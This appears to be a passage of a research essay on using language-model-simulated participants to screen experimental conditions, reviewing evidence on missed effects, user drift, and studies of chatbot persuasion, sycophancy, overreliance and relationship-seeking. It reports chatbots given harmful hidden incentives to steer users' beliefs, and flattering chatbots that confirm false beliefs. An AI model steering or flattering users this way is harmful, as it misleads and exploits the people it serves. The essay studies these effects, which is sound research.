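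Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive more closely resembles screening. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each test many interventions. The correlations were lower in this archive. Sampling noise in the human results somewhat weakens any such correlation, compared with the correlation with the true effects, but megastudies are large, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

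### Marketing tests and a trimmed study

Companies have large numbers of past experiments, many of them unpublished. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 marketing tests from a large e-commerce service. For each test, they built 1,000 simulated customers from the profiles of real participants, showed each one both versions, and asked whether the customer would click.

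The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70 percent of the tests. If it was wrong equally often for improvements and for harmful changes, a team that dropped every change with a negative simulated effect would have lost about 30 percent of the improvements. By the formula above, with zero as the median effect, 70 percent agreement on direction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. Most of the real effects were small, so the historical tests must have got some directions wrong, and the simulation may be a little more accurate than these figures.

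Hut and Masoero also converted each result into a decision to launch, to reject or to call the test inconclusive. The simulated decision matched the historical one 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The standard error was 6 points, so this is barely distinguishable from chance. Decisions differed mainly because the simulation exaggerated effects, which turned inconclusive results into confident ones. In 16 of the tests, a correction fitted to customers' behavior before each experiment cut the squared error in effect sizes by a factor of about 77. But shrinking an exaggerated effect doesn't correct its direction, and a team would drop an improvement if the simulation got the direction wrong. Hut and Masoero still list flagging likely losers among the uses for which the method might be good enough.

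Some researchers already scale down human studies based on simulation results. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested software that learns how a user likes summaries to be written. They first ran it on participants simulated by GPT-4o, with four target audiences and 20 articles. The simulated scores stopped improving after the first round of learning, so they gave human participants only 10 articles. They also cut the number of audiences to two.

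The human results then differed from the simulation on the part that both covered. In the simulation, both learning methods quickly beat the baseline. Among people, the summaries improved significantly between the first and last rounds under only one method, and Gröner and Chiou distrust even that improvement because the participants seemed tired and were simply deleting sentences. The sample was only 30 people across three groups. Still, nobody has human results for the two audiences that Gröner and Chiou cut or for articles 11 to 20, and the only reason to expect no effect there is a simulation that matched people poorly elsewhere in the study.

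### Has the model already read the answer?

Replaying published experiments can make a simulator look more sensitive than it will be in use. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for using these models in economics, argues that published experiments are probably in the training data, so a model should be tested on whether it can simulate behavior in entirely new designs. A screening team always needs the simulator to do this, because the team could look up the human result for any condition that had already been published.

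The best evidence that GPT-4 isn't just copying known results comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues. They separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted publicly before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations remained high. But an unpublished experiment may still test a familiar kind of message on a familiar kind of question, and a model can predict its result from hundreds of similar experiments.

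Training on descriptions of an effect doesn't ensure that a model will reproduce it, either. Psychology textbooks describe the framing experiment at length, and any large model can explain it. Yet the simulated participants in Liu and colleagues' benchmark often failed to show the effect when answering the questions themselves. So memorization raises scores in replays by an amount that is hard to estimate, but it doesn't make them uniformly high.

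Some published effects are false, and a simulator that doesn't show them is right. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project, also published in *Nature*, in which 292 researchers retested findings from 164 published studies. About half of the findings held up, often with weaker effects than originally reported. A failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is false, but a count of misses shouldn't assume that every published effect is real.

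The share of published effects that a simulator reproduces can overstate or understate its sensitivity to real effects, because some published effects are false. Suppose that a simulator reproduces 77 percent of a set of published effects, the middle of Cui and colleagues' range, and that half of those effects are false. If it reproduces 60 percent of the false effects, it must reproduce 94 percent of the real ones. If it reproduces 90 percent of the false effects, perhaps because the papers were in its training data, it reproduces only 64 percent of the real ones. Liu and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because they required later human support, as are Ashokkumar and colleagues' because the experiments in their archive were registered in advance.

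### Realistic answers without the effect

When a team has no human results to check against, realistic simulated answers are weak evidence that the simulator can reproduce treatment effects. The averages may match real surveys, and the personas may differ from one another as real people do, but most of the variation in people's answers has nothing to do with the treatment. With two groups of equal size, an effect of 0.2 SD accounts for about 1 percent of the variance. A simulator that reproduced the other 99 percent perfectly but ignored the treatment could therefore do very well on any test of realism and still screen out every condition.

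In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared how closely LLMs reproduce people's answers with how accurately they estimate treatment effects. In the original experiment, 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages about climate change or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then simulated each participant. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary regression models fitted to the human data did only slightly better, with errors of 23 to 24 points. But the simulations' errors in the effects were 8.7 to 9.4 points, about double those of the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the effects was only 0.10.

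They then imitated a researcher who has to choose a prompt before knowing any effects. Using only people who had seen no message, they looked for the prompt that produced the most realistic answers. The prompt they chose gave the model examples from similar respondents, and it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For pro-environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt told the model to reason from the person's values to their beliefs and then to their behavior. It made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but its answers weren't consistently the most realistic.

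These are small, dated models, and the size of the errors may differ in better ones, but the reason for the divergence still applies. An effect is a difference between two averages, so an error cancels out only if it is the same in both conditions. A team can't find out whether its simulator's errors cancel by checking only the control group's answers.

### Would experts or a small pilot do better?

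A team that stops using simulation still can't test every condition on people. It has to choose conditions some other way, usually by expert judgment or small human pilots, and those methods will produce false negatives too. Simulated participants are fairly judged by whether they miss more effects than those methods do.

*Forecasting Social Science* analyzes 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects; results are now available for 66 of them. On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, as language models do, but their average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other forecasters.

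In direct comparisons, GPT-4 has roughly matched groups of experts at predicting experimental results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts on the survey experiments and as pooled expert forecasts on the megastudies.

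Experts and simulators can be equally accurate and still miss different conditions. Bickley reports that in Ashokkumar and colleagues' data, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which could happen only if their errors were partly different. A team could therefore test a condition on people when either the simulator or a panel of experts predicts an effect. This would recover some of the effects that one of them misses, but it would require more human tests.

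A pilot experiment with 50 people in each group has about a 17 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD at the 5 percent significance level. A team that drops every condition without a significant pilot result will lose about 83 percent of its effects of that size. Nearly every simulator discussed here is more sensitive than such a pilot, but many also have false positive rates far above the pilot's 5 percent.

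Using the pilot to rank conditions makes more sense than requiring significance. Suppose the real effects vary across conditions with a standard deviation of 0.1 SD, and all conditions share one control group. Errors in the control group then shift every estimate equally and don't affect the ranking. A pilot with 50 people per condition produces estimates that correlate at about 0.58 with the real effects, and it keeps 70 percent of the above-median conditions when the top half pass. Under these assumptions, a simulator whose estimates correlate at 0.5 with the real effects ranks the conditions as well as a pilot with 33 people per condition. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranks them as well as a pilot with 260 people per condition, or 26,000 people for 100 chatbot versions. A team that could count on that correlation for its own conditions would have little reason not to use the simulator.

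But a pilot and a simulator with the same correlation miss effects for different reasons. A pilot misses an effect when the people it recruits happen to give answers that hide it, so recruiting more people helps. Pooling eight pilots of 50 people per group raises the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD from 17 percent to about 81 percent. A large simulation misses effects because it is biased, and running it again with eight times as many simulated participants only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong value.

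The difference is greatest when several conditions work in the same way. Suppose that ten of the chatbot versions share a feature that raises reliance by 0.2 SD. If the simulator doesn't react to that feature, it will miss all ten effects. If the team instead tests each version in a separate pilot with 50 people per group, each pilot will probably miss the effect, but the chance that all ten miss it is only about 16 percent.

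## Why would a simulated participant fail to react to something that moves people?

A simulated effect near zero can have at least six causes. They are worth separating because adding simulated participants or improving the prompt reduces only some of them.

### Nearly identical answers

In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and learn that a distant branch of the store sells one of them for less. The saving is the same in both conditions, but people are more willing to make the trip when the discount is on the cheap item. In a large replication, 49 percent would make the trip for the cheap item and 32 percent for the expensive one. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, asked GPT-3.5 the same question 520 times in each condition. It chose to make the trip every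 time, so the 17-point difference disappeared.

A model can answer a question of taste or judgment as if it had one right answer, which Park and colleagues call the "correct answer" effect. It prevented them from analyzing 6 of their 14 studies as planned. In one case they tried varying the personas with random combinations of demographic characteristics, but in all 982 runs the model still judged it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others.

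When nearly all simulated participants give the same answer, an effect is hard to detect because it barely changes the share who give that answer. Suppose a condition multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 1.65. If half of the participants say yes in the control group, the condition raises the share to 62 percent. If 99.9 percent already say yes, it raises the share only to 99.94 percent.

Newer models vary their answers more, though still less than people do. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of real people from their answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the same model gave without a persona than to the answers of the people they were supposed to copy. Most of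 these results come from GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the twins overall.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked 391 British participants for their opinions on topics such as universal basic income before and after they read three Reddit comments, and used the models to simulate each participant. Most of the models produced too many neutral opinions and too few extreme ones. Simulated participants still changed their minds more often than people did, but in smaller steps.

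Training may still make simulated participants nearly unresponsive on sensitive topics. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment in which leading statements about immigration hardly changed the answers of participants simulated with Gemini 3 Flash. They suspect the cause is the model's training to express neutral points of view. The experiment used only ten personas and had no human comparison, so it is weak evidence.

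### Wording that changes the meaning

A condition often differs from the control by only a few words, and the simulator has to react to what those words mean. Schröder and colleagues slightly changed 30 moral scenarios on which models and people had agreed almost perfectly. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated working to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6, and *rightfully* convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. A team using the model to compare the two versions would have seen almost no difference, while people's ratings differed by almost four points.

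Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording changed human ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the new scenarios are very odd (in one, somebody closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito), and people disagreed widely about them. The models are also old, and a current one would probably respond to the word "rightfully".

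Recent models do react to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products after a cue that presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical errand. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after the treat cue. The theory of human choice they were testing predicts that such a cue makes people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26 percent of model-cue combinations showed both changes. A team that screened the cue alone would therefore see an effect, but one testing whether the cue makes shoppers tolerate a price increase might not. No people answered these questions, so the models were compared with a theory and earlier studies.

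Pohl and colleagues found a similar gap with whole arguments. They asked people and simulated participants to rank the three comments by how convincing they were, and the correlation between the human and simulated rankings was about zero for all six models. People also disagreed a lot with one another, so there may have been little for a model to predict. The result is still discouraging for a team that wants to screen persuasive messages.

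### Too much textbook reasoning

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive amount, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the sum. If a condition makes people angrier about low offers, so that they reject more of them, a simulated player who always accepts can't show this effect.

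Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general rule for well-known games:

human choice = textbook choice + *δ*

model's choice = textbook choice

Here *δ* is the systematic departure that comes from people's limited ability to calculate. Teo argues that models lack it because they retrieve the solution from their training text. If so, any condition that works by changing *δ* would have no effect on simulated participants. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly describes models as consistent, rational agents that may struggle to reproduce human irrationality.

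The rule doesn't always hold. Teo's own review of the literature includes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. The textbook choice is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. Sun and colleagues also found that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the influence of context, which isn't what one would expect if models simply calculated the best choice.

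Peng and colleagues' evidence is more useful for screening. Their twins failed to show the compromise effect, in which people favor the middle option, or the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. A team that checked its simulator on the classic experiment would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have screened out the new default.

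### A different person in each condition

A language model fills in details about a participant that the prompt leaves out, and it can base them on the experimental condition. Lin and colleagues give the example of two AI health coaches, each talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms, the model may infer that the first man is a serious athlete and the second isn't. Lin and colleagues call this "user drift". In a human experiment, random assignment balances the groups, and a coach can't change who the participants were beforehand.

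Suppose the technical coach lowers every man's satisfaction by 0.4 points, and athletes are 1 point more satisfied than other men with any coach. If 70 percent of the simulated men are athletes under the technical coach and 30 percent under the general one, then

simulated effect = real effect + drift = −0.4 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 1 = 0

A simulated participant may show no reaction because the model imagines a different person in each condition, and the difference between those people cancels the effect. A difference of the same size in the opposite direction would double the measured effect. Using the same persona in both conditions doesn't prevent this, because the model can still imagine a different person from the same description.

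In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on whether they would buy 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. People bought less as prices rose, but GPT-4o-mini's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell. When Gui and Toubia had the model fill in other details of the scene, a higher price came with a higher remembered price and a higher price for the competing product, so the simulated shopper was in effect in a store where prices were generally higher.

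To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about things the condition can't have changed, such as race or citizenship. They then compare the answers *Z* between conditions *A* = 1 and *A* = 0 for the same persona *L*, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |P(*Z* | *A* = 1, *L*) − P(*Z* | *A* = 0, *L*)|

A distance of 0 means identical answers and 1 means no overlap. In the coach example, asking whether the man was already an athlete would give a distance of 0.4. Lin and colleagues found substantial distances in most of their tests, which used a survey and conversations with book and film recommenders. In the film conversations, two of the weakest models drifted least, perhaps because they were worse at inferring who would be having such a conversation. If so, better models alone won't remove the problem. The check can miss drift, since answers about citizenship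 may stay the same while the imagined man's fitness changes.

### Causes that never reach the model

Park and colleagues started with 28 studies and excluded half before collecting any data, because the designs used pictures, handwriting, changes of font or other features that GPT-3.5 couldn't handle. Similarly, when a team simulates a voice assistant from transcripts, the model doesn't receive the tone of voice. If a warm and a flat voice speak the same words, the two prompts are identical, and the simulated effect is zero apart from random variation. Many current models accept sound and images, but according to *Beyond Averages* (2026), researchers haven't systematically evaluated how such input affects the match with human answers.

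The prompt can describe moods and fatigue, but only if the team already suspects that they matter. Mentioning a factor can also give it too much weight. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing drink, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less, and never if it cost more.

Changes over time are even harder to simulate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) simulated a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. In the simulations, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, even though the models had access to what had happened in earlier rounds.

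Letting players punish one another makes people contribute more. Teo reports that punishment had no effect in the simulations, so screening would have dropped a condition with a well-known effect. The models were all from the Qwen 2.5 family and had at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. But ten rounds in one sitting are easier to simulate than a habit that forms over six weeks. The prompt can specify that a user has had the product for six weeks, but the model still has to predict how that time affected the user.

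### Effects on a few people

Suppose a message in a dieting app raises anxiety about food by 1.5 SD among the 8 percent of users who have had an eating disorder, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect on people is 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.12 SD, which would exceed a threshold of 0.1 SD.

The team's personas are short biographies of typical users, and only 2 percent mention an eating disorder. If the model also shows only half of the real reaction, the simulated effect is 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 SD, and the team drops the message. Simulating only users with that history would have shown an effect of 0.75 SD, but the team would have needed to know to look at that group. Confirmation with human participants is also unreliable here, because with 390 people per group, the chance of detecting the average effect of 0.12 SD is below 40 percent.

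There is some evidence for both assumptions about the simulator. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. In Pohl and colleagues' study, people changed their opinions rarely but by larger amounts, whereas the models produced small changes in many simulated participants. If 5 people in 100 move by two points and 10 simulated participants in 100 move by one, the average change is the same. But a team that counted only changes of two points or more would find them in 5 percent of people and in none of the simulated participants.

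### Noise and bias in the simulator

A larger simulation reduces noise but not bias. With *n* independent simulated participants per group and effects measured in SD,

expected squared error = bias² + 2/*n*

If the bias is 0.15 SD, going from 1,000 to 100,000 participants per group reduces the typical error from 0.157 to 0.150 SD. Each cause of a missed effect responds differently to a larger simulation:

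| Cause | What happens as simulated participants are added |
|---|---|
| Nearly identical answers | A tiny shift may become significant, but it stays tiny |
| Overlooked wording | The estimate settles near zero |
| Textbook reasoning | The estimate settles on the textbook player's reaction |
| User drift | The estimate settles on the real effect plus the drift |
| Cause missing from the prompt | The estimate settles at zero |
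| Small vulnerable group | The group's reaction becomes measurable, but its share of the average stays wrong |

A larger simulation prevents only misses due to chance, such as when random variation hides a real reaction among 20 vulnerable personas. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that whether known effects replicated depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not significantly on the number of simulated people or the amount of background information. Its replication score ranged from 0.22 with the worst paraphrase of the prompt to 0.59 with the best. A team with a budget for 1,000 simulated participants would therefore do better to spread them over 20 paraphrases than to use one, because averaging can reduce errors specific to one wording, though not errors that all the wordings share.

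Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, adds noise without adding different kinds of people. Teo pooled several models and settings instead. This raised the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the 0.200 in people, but did not reproduce the decline in contributions.

### Which repairs have worked?

For drift, Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price is randomly drawn. This reduced the error in predicted purchase rates for every GPT model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 0.53 to 0.40. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior, which may explain some of the improvement.

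More detailed personas help if the details are relevant to the condition. In Lin and colleagues' survey, adding income, education and similar facts at first increased drift for several models, while adding answers to questions about the topic reduced it. Less drift doesn't establish that the simulated effects were right, because they didn't measure agreement with human effects. Gui and Toubia compared their simulations with people and found that extra persona details improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it.

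Pohl and colleagues got the largest improvement from real starting opinions. Five of the six models showed no systematic bias in the final opinions when given the opinion each participant actually held before reading the comments, but all six failed when they had to invent it. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A team could collect starting opinions in a short survey, which costs much less than testing every condition, but this corrects only the starting point, not the reaction to the comments.

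Asking the model to reason explicitly is not a safe fix. *Beyond Averages* found that it can make the model's answers match the distribution of human answers less closely.

Further training on human data has made models much more accurate on tasks similar to the training data. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on their survey and tested it on groups of products that they had left out of the training. The average error fell to 0.13, and to 0.11 when the training and test prompts both described the experiment. But Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments, did little better than the original Llama on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios. Centaur's ratings moved by 1.25 points on average, compared with 1.18 for the original Llama and 2.20 for people.

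## Which effects of AI on people could the screening hide?

In studies of susceptibility to AI (how readily AI systems persuade, flatter or mislead people or make them dependent), the simulated participant plays a chatbot's user. Several teams have compared simulated users, or a model's predictions about users, with real people. Some simulators missed the effects of a chatbot's agreement, confident wording and warmth, and some overreacted to very weak persuasion. None of these comparisons covered effects that take weeks to develop, which screening could probably hide most easily.

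### Belief change after one conversation

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The six conditions varied whether the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, a benevolent one or none, and whether it used the person's profile. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Their ratings changed by about 16 points on average, regardless of direction.

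Four models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The predicted and real changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. But the real changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so even GPT-4o, the most accurate model, had a typical error of 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everybody.

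The models also erred in different directions. On average, GPT-4o predicted 1.3 points too little change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 2.1 and 2.8 points too much. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost no average error. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions.

These errors matter for screening only if they differ between conditions. Shen and colleagues found a significant difference only for Llama, which overestimated belief change when the incentive was harmful. But their test compared only the sizes of the errors, so it could have missed the difference if a model's predictions were 10 points too high in one condition and 10 points too low in another.

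All four models did worst when the chatbot used a person's profile to steer that person toward something benevolent, with correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34. With a harmful incentive and the same kind of profile, GPT-4o reached 0.54. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant influence is easier to predict than subtle influence. If they are right, screening would tend to miss subtle influence, though six conditions are weak evidence for a general rule. The task was also easier than simulation, because the models read what real users had written, while a simulated participant has to write the user's half of the conversation as well.

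A team could instead screen chatbots with software that scores text for manipulative language. Shen and colleagues applied nine such scores to their conversations. Eight of them had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached 0.14. These tools may be good at recognizing manipulative text, as intended, but using most of them to choose which chatbots to test for belief change would be little better than choosing at random.

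### Giving way to repetition

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured people's beliefs after every message in a conversation with GPT-5. GPT-5 argued against each person's view on a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid", usually over four turns. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs. The rest shifted substantially early on and then moved partly back.

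Moore and colleagues then replaced the person with three simulated targets. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second also had a description of how the relevant beliefs depend on one another. The third stored its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the software updated by rule after each message. It used a language model only to break the arguments into parts and write the replies.

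One persuader only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. On a belief scale from 0 to 1, this repetition moved the ordinary target 0.076 further than GPT-5's arguments did, and the second target 0.098 further. It moved the Bayesian target 0.069 less than the arguments did.

Some of that movement was confusion rather than persuasion. In one of the paper's examples, the persuader kept denying that governments should have the right to censor the internet, but the target's belief that they should have it rose from 0.03 to 0.92. The measure includes cases like this because it counts movement in either direction. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by movement in the intended direction, repetition still came second with the ordinary target and first with the second target, ahead of several frontier models. It came last with the Bayesian target.

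A team that screened with the ordinary target and could test only two of the six persuaders on people would have chosen bare repetition and one frontier model, and dropped the other four frontier models. Moore and colleagues assume that repetition is unpersuasive, but they didn't test it on people. It is also unclear whether the Bayesian target predicts people much better than the ordinary one. A language model rated the Bayesian target's conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 out of 100, against 80 for people and 65 for the ordinary target). But when the simulators started from real people's beliefs, the average error in reproducing those people's final beliefs was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for each of the others.

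### Agreement and disagreement

Sycophancy affects people partly by sparing them disagreement. Screening can detect that part of the effect only if simulated users react differently to a chatbot that agrees and one that doesn't. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. It compared the user's actual next message with one that a simulated user wrote at the same point, using a language model to label whether each message pushed back.

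| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

The Claude figures are rough because they come from about 200 conversations per model. Still, a team that compared an agreeable chatbot with a blunt one, using pushback as the outcome, would have seen no effect with participants simulated by Luna and a larger effect than in humans with participants simulated by Opus. Both are current models, so the problem isn't confined to the small or dated simulators in older studies.

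Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a language model had judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 58 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, which was supposed to hold the same belief, objected that the argument rested on an artifact of the coordinate system. This is a problem when simulating users for research on sycophancy, because much of the harm a flattering chatbot can do comes from confirming false beliefs.

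Huang's result depends somewhat on what counts as pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by restating its request ("I meant ..."), and Huang estimates that about half of these messages were really insistence. Counting 30 to 50 percent of them as pushback leaves Luna's difference 5 to 8 points below the human one, and counting all of them removes the gap. The chatbots also weren't randomly assigned to challenge or endorse people, so the human difference may partly reflect the kinds of conversation in which they challenged or endorsed.

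Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, restored a difference about as large as the one in humans. Showing it real users' replies to similar messages did not restore it. But the successful prompt described the effect Huang was looking for, and a team can write such a prompt only for an effect it already suspects.

Real users can also react by leaving. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulators couldn't represent declining willingness in the particular people who really became less willing. A team that screened sales chatbots on simulated customers could miss a version that drives real ones away.

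### Reliance on confident answers

The most extreme miss in these comparisons concerns overreliance. When Wang and Hu reran the Rel-A.I. experiment with language models, even their largest, a compressed 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, failed to reproduce one of the biggest effects in the human data. On law questions, people relied on the chatbot 7 percent of the time when its wording was hesitant and 83 percent of the time when it was confident. For Qwen, the figures were 0 and 2 percent.

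The same model, Qwen, greatly exaggerated a minor effect. With confident wording, people relied on answers to college mathematics questions only 7 percentage points more often than on answers to law questions. Qwen's rates were 55 percent for mathematics and 2 percent for law. A team using Qwen to rank these comparisons would have put the subject of the question near the top and confident wording in legal answers near the bottom, which is the reverse of their order in the human data.

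Wang and Hu tested no frontier model, so the strongest current simulators may do much better. The human figures come from 50 people, but sampling error can't explain why the simulators missed the effect on law questions, which was 76 percentage points in people. Effects that large are rare, and there is little reason to trust a simulator that misses one to detect an effect of 0.2 SD.

### Liking a chatbot and warming to it

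Simulated users did better at choosing between chatbots in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. Two of the chatbots had further training on human preferences, a third received information about the user in its prompt, and the fourth was the unmodified model. GPT-4o then played each participant, had its own conversations with the same chatbots and ranked them.

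Real and simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order overall, and the strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.98 between the two groups. A team that kept the best two chatbots based on the simulations would have kept the two that people liked most. The simulations were poor at predicting individual preferences, with the simulated user picking the same favorite as the real one in 32 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This matters less for screening, which mostly relies on averages, than it would for a study of personal taste.

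The simulation did worse at showing *why* people preferred a chatbot. People were somewhat more likely to rank a chatbot first if it sought a relationship with them, by building rapport or claiming shared experiences (an odds ratio of 1.12, where 1 means no effect). For simulated users, the ratio works out to about 0.96. Simulated users favored flattering chatbots about as much as people did. A team that varied each trait separately in simulation would probably have kept flattery to test on people and dropped relationship-seeking.

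The conversations suggest that this is because the simulated users started out warm and stayed that way whatever the chatbot did. Their messages averaged 4.4 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 2.2 for real users' messages. Real users tended to become slightly warmer in their next message when a chatbot became warmer, but simulated users didn't. Any experiment that used them to test whether a friendly chatbot draws people into a relationship would therefore have found almost nothing.

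GPT-4o is an old model, and a team could choose a less eager simulator. Two other problems are harder to notice. The simulated users ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 45 percent of the time and the one listed last 7 percent of the time, so a team that forgets to shuffle the order could drop a condition because of its position. Compared with real conversations, simulated ones were most uniform when they were about emotional well-being.

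Simulated psychiatric patients are too uniform as well. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that across 17 models they varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score on a questionnaire. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Larger models, published personas and explicit reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The paper didn't test reactions to a chatbot, but it implies that a simulated sample may contain almost nobody with, say, severe insomnia and few other symptoms, so screening could miss advice that harms such people.

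### Dependence, habit and other slow effects

A one-session simulation could miss an effect that builds up over weeks. The clearest human evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two trials in Britain. In one, 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers varied the chatbot from cold and formal to intensely warm and personal by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths.

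The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The last column is an inference from the design, since Kirk and colleagues didn't simulate the trials.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold over four weeks | What one simulated session could show |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 11 points in the first session, 4 by the twentieth | The early advantage, but not its decline |
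| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 points | A first reaction, but not the increase over the month |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points (1.3 and not significant after a single conversation) | Probably nothing, if the simulation is accurate |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 4.9 points (0.9 and not significant after a single conversation) | Probably nothing, if the simulation is accurate |

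Even an accurate simulator would therefore have led a team to drop the last two effects, because it would have simulated the wrong length of exposure. The human comparison is imperfect because people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and a single conversation may have had an effect that faded before the month was up. A significant result in one trial and a nonsignificant result in the other also don't establish that the two effects differ.

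Testing only a single session could even lead to the wrong conclusion. Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but after a month warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People also grew to like the cold versions more, so a company that screened for appeal in the first session would have dropped a chatbot that users come to appreciate.

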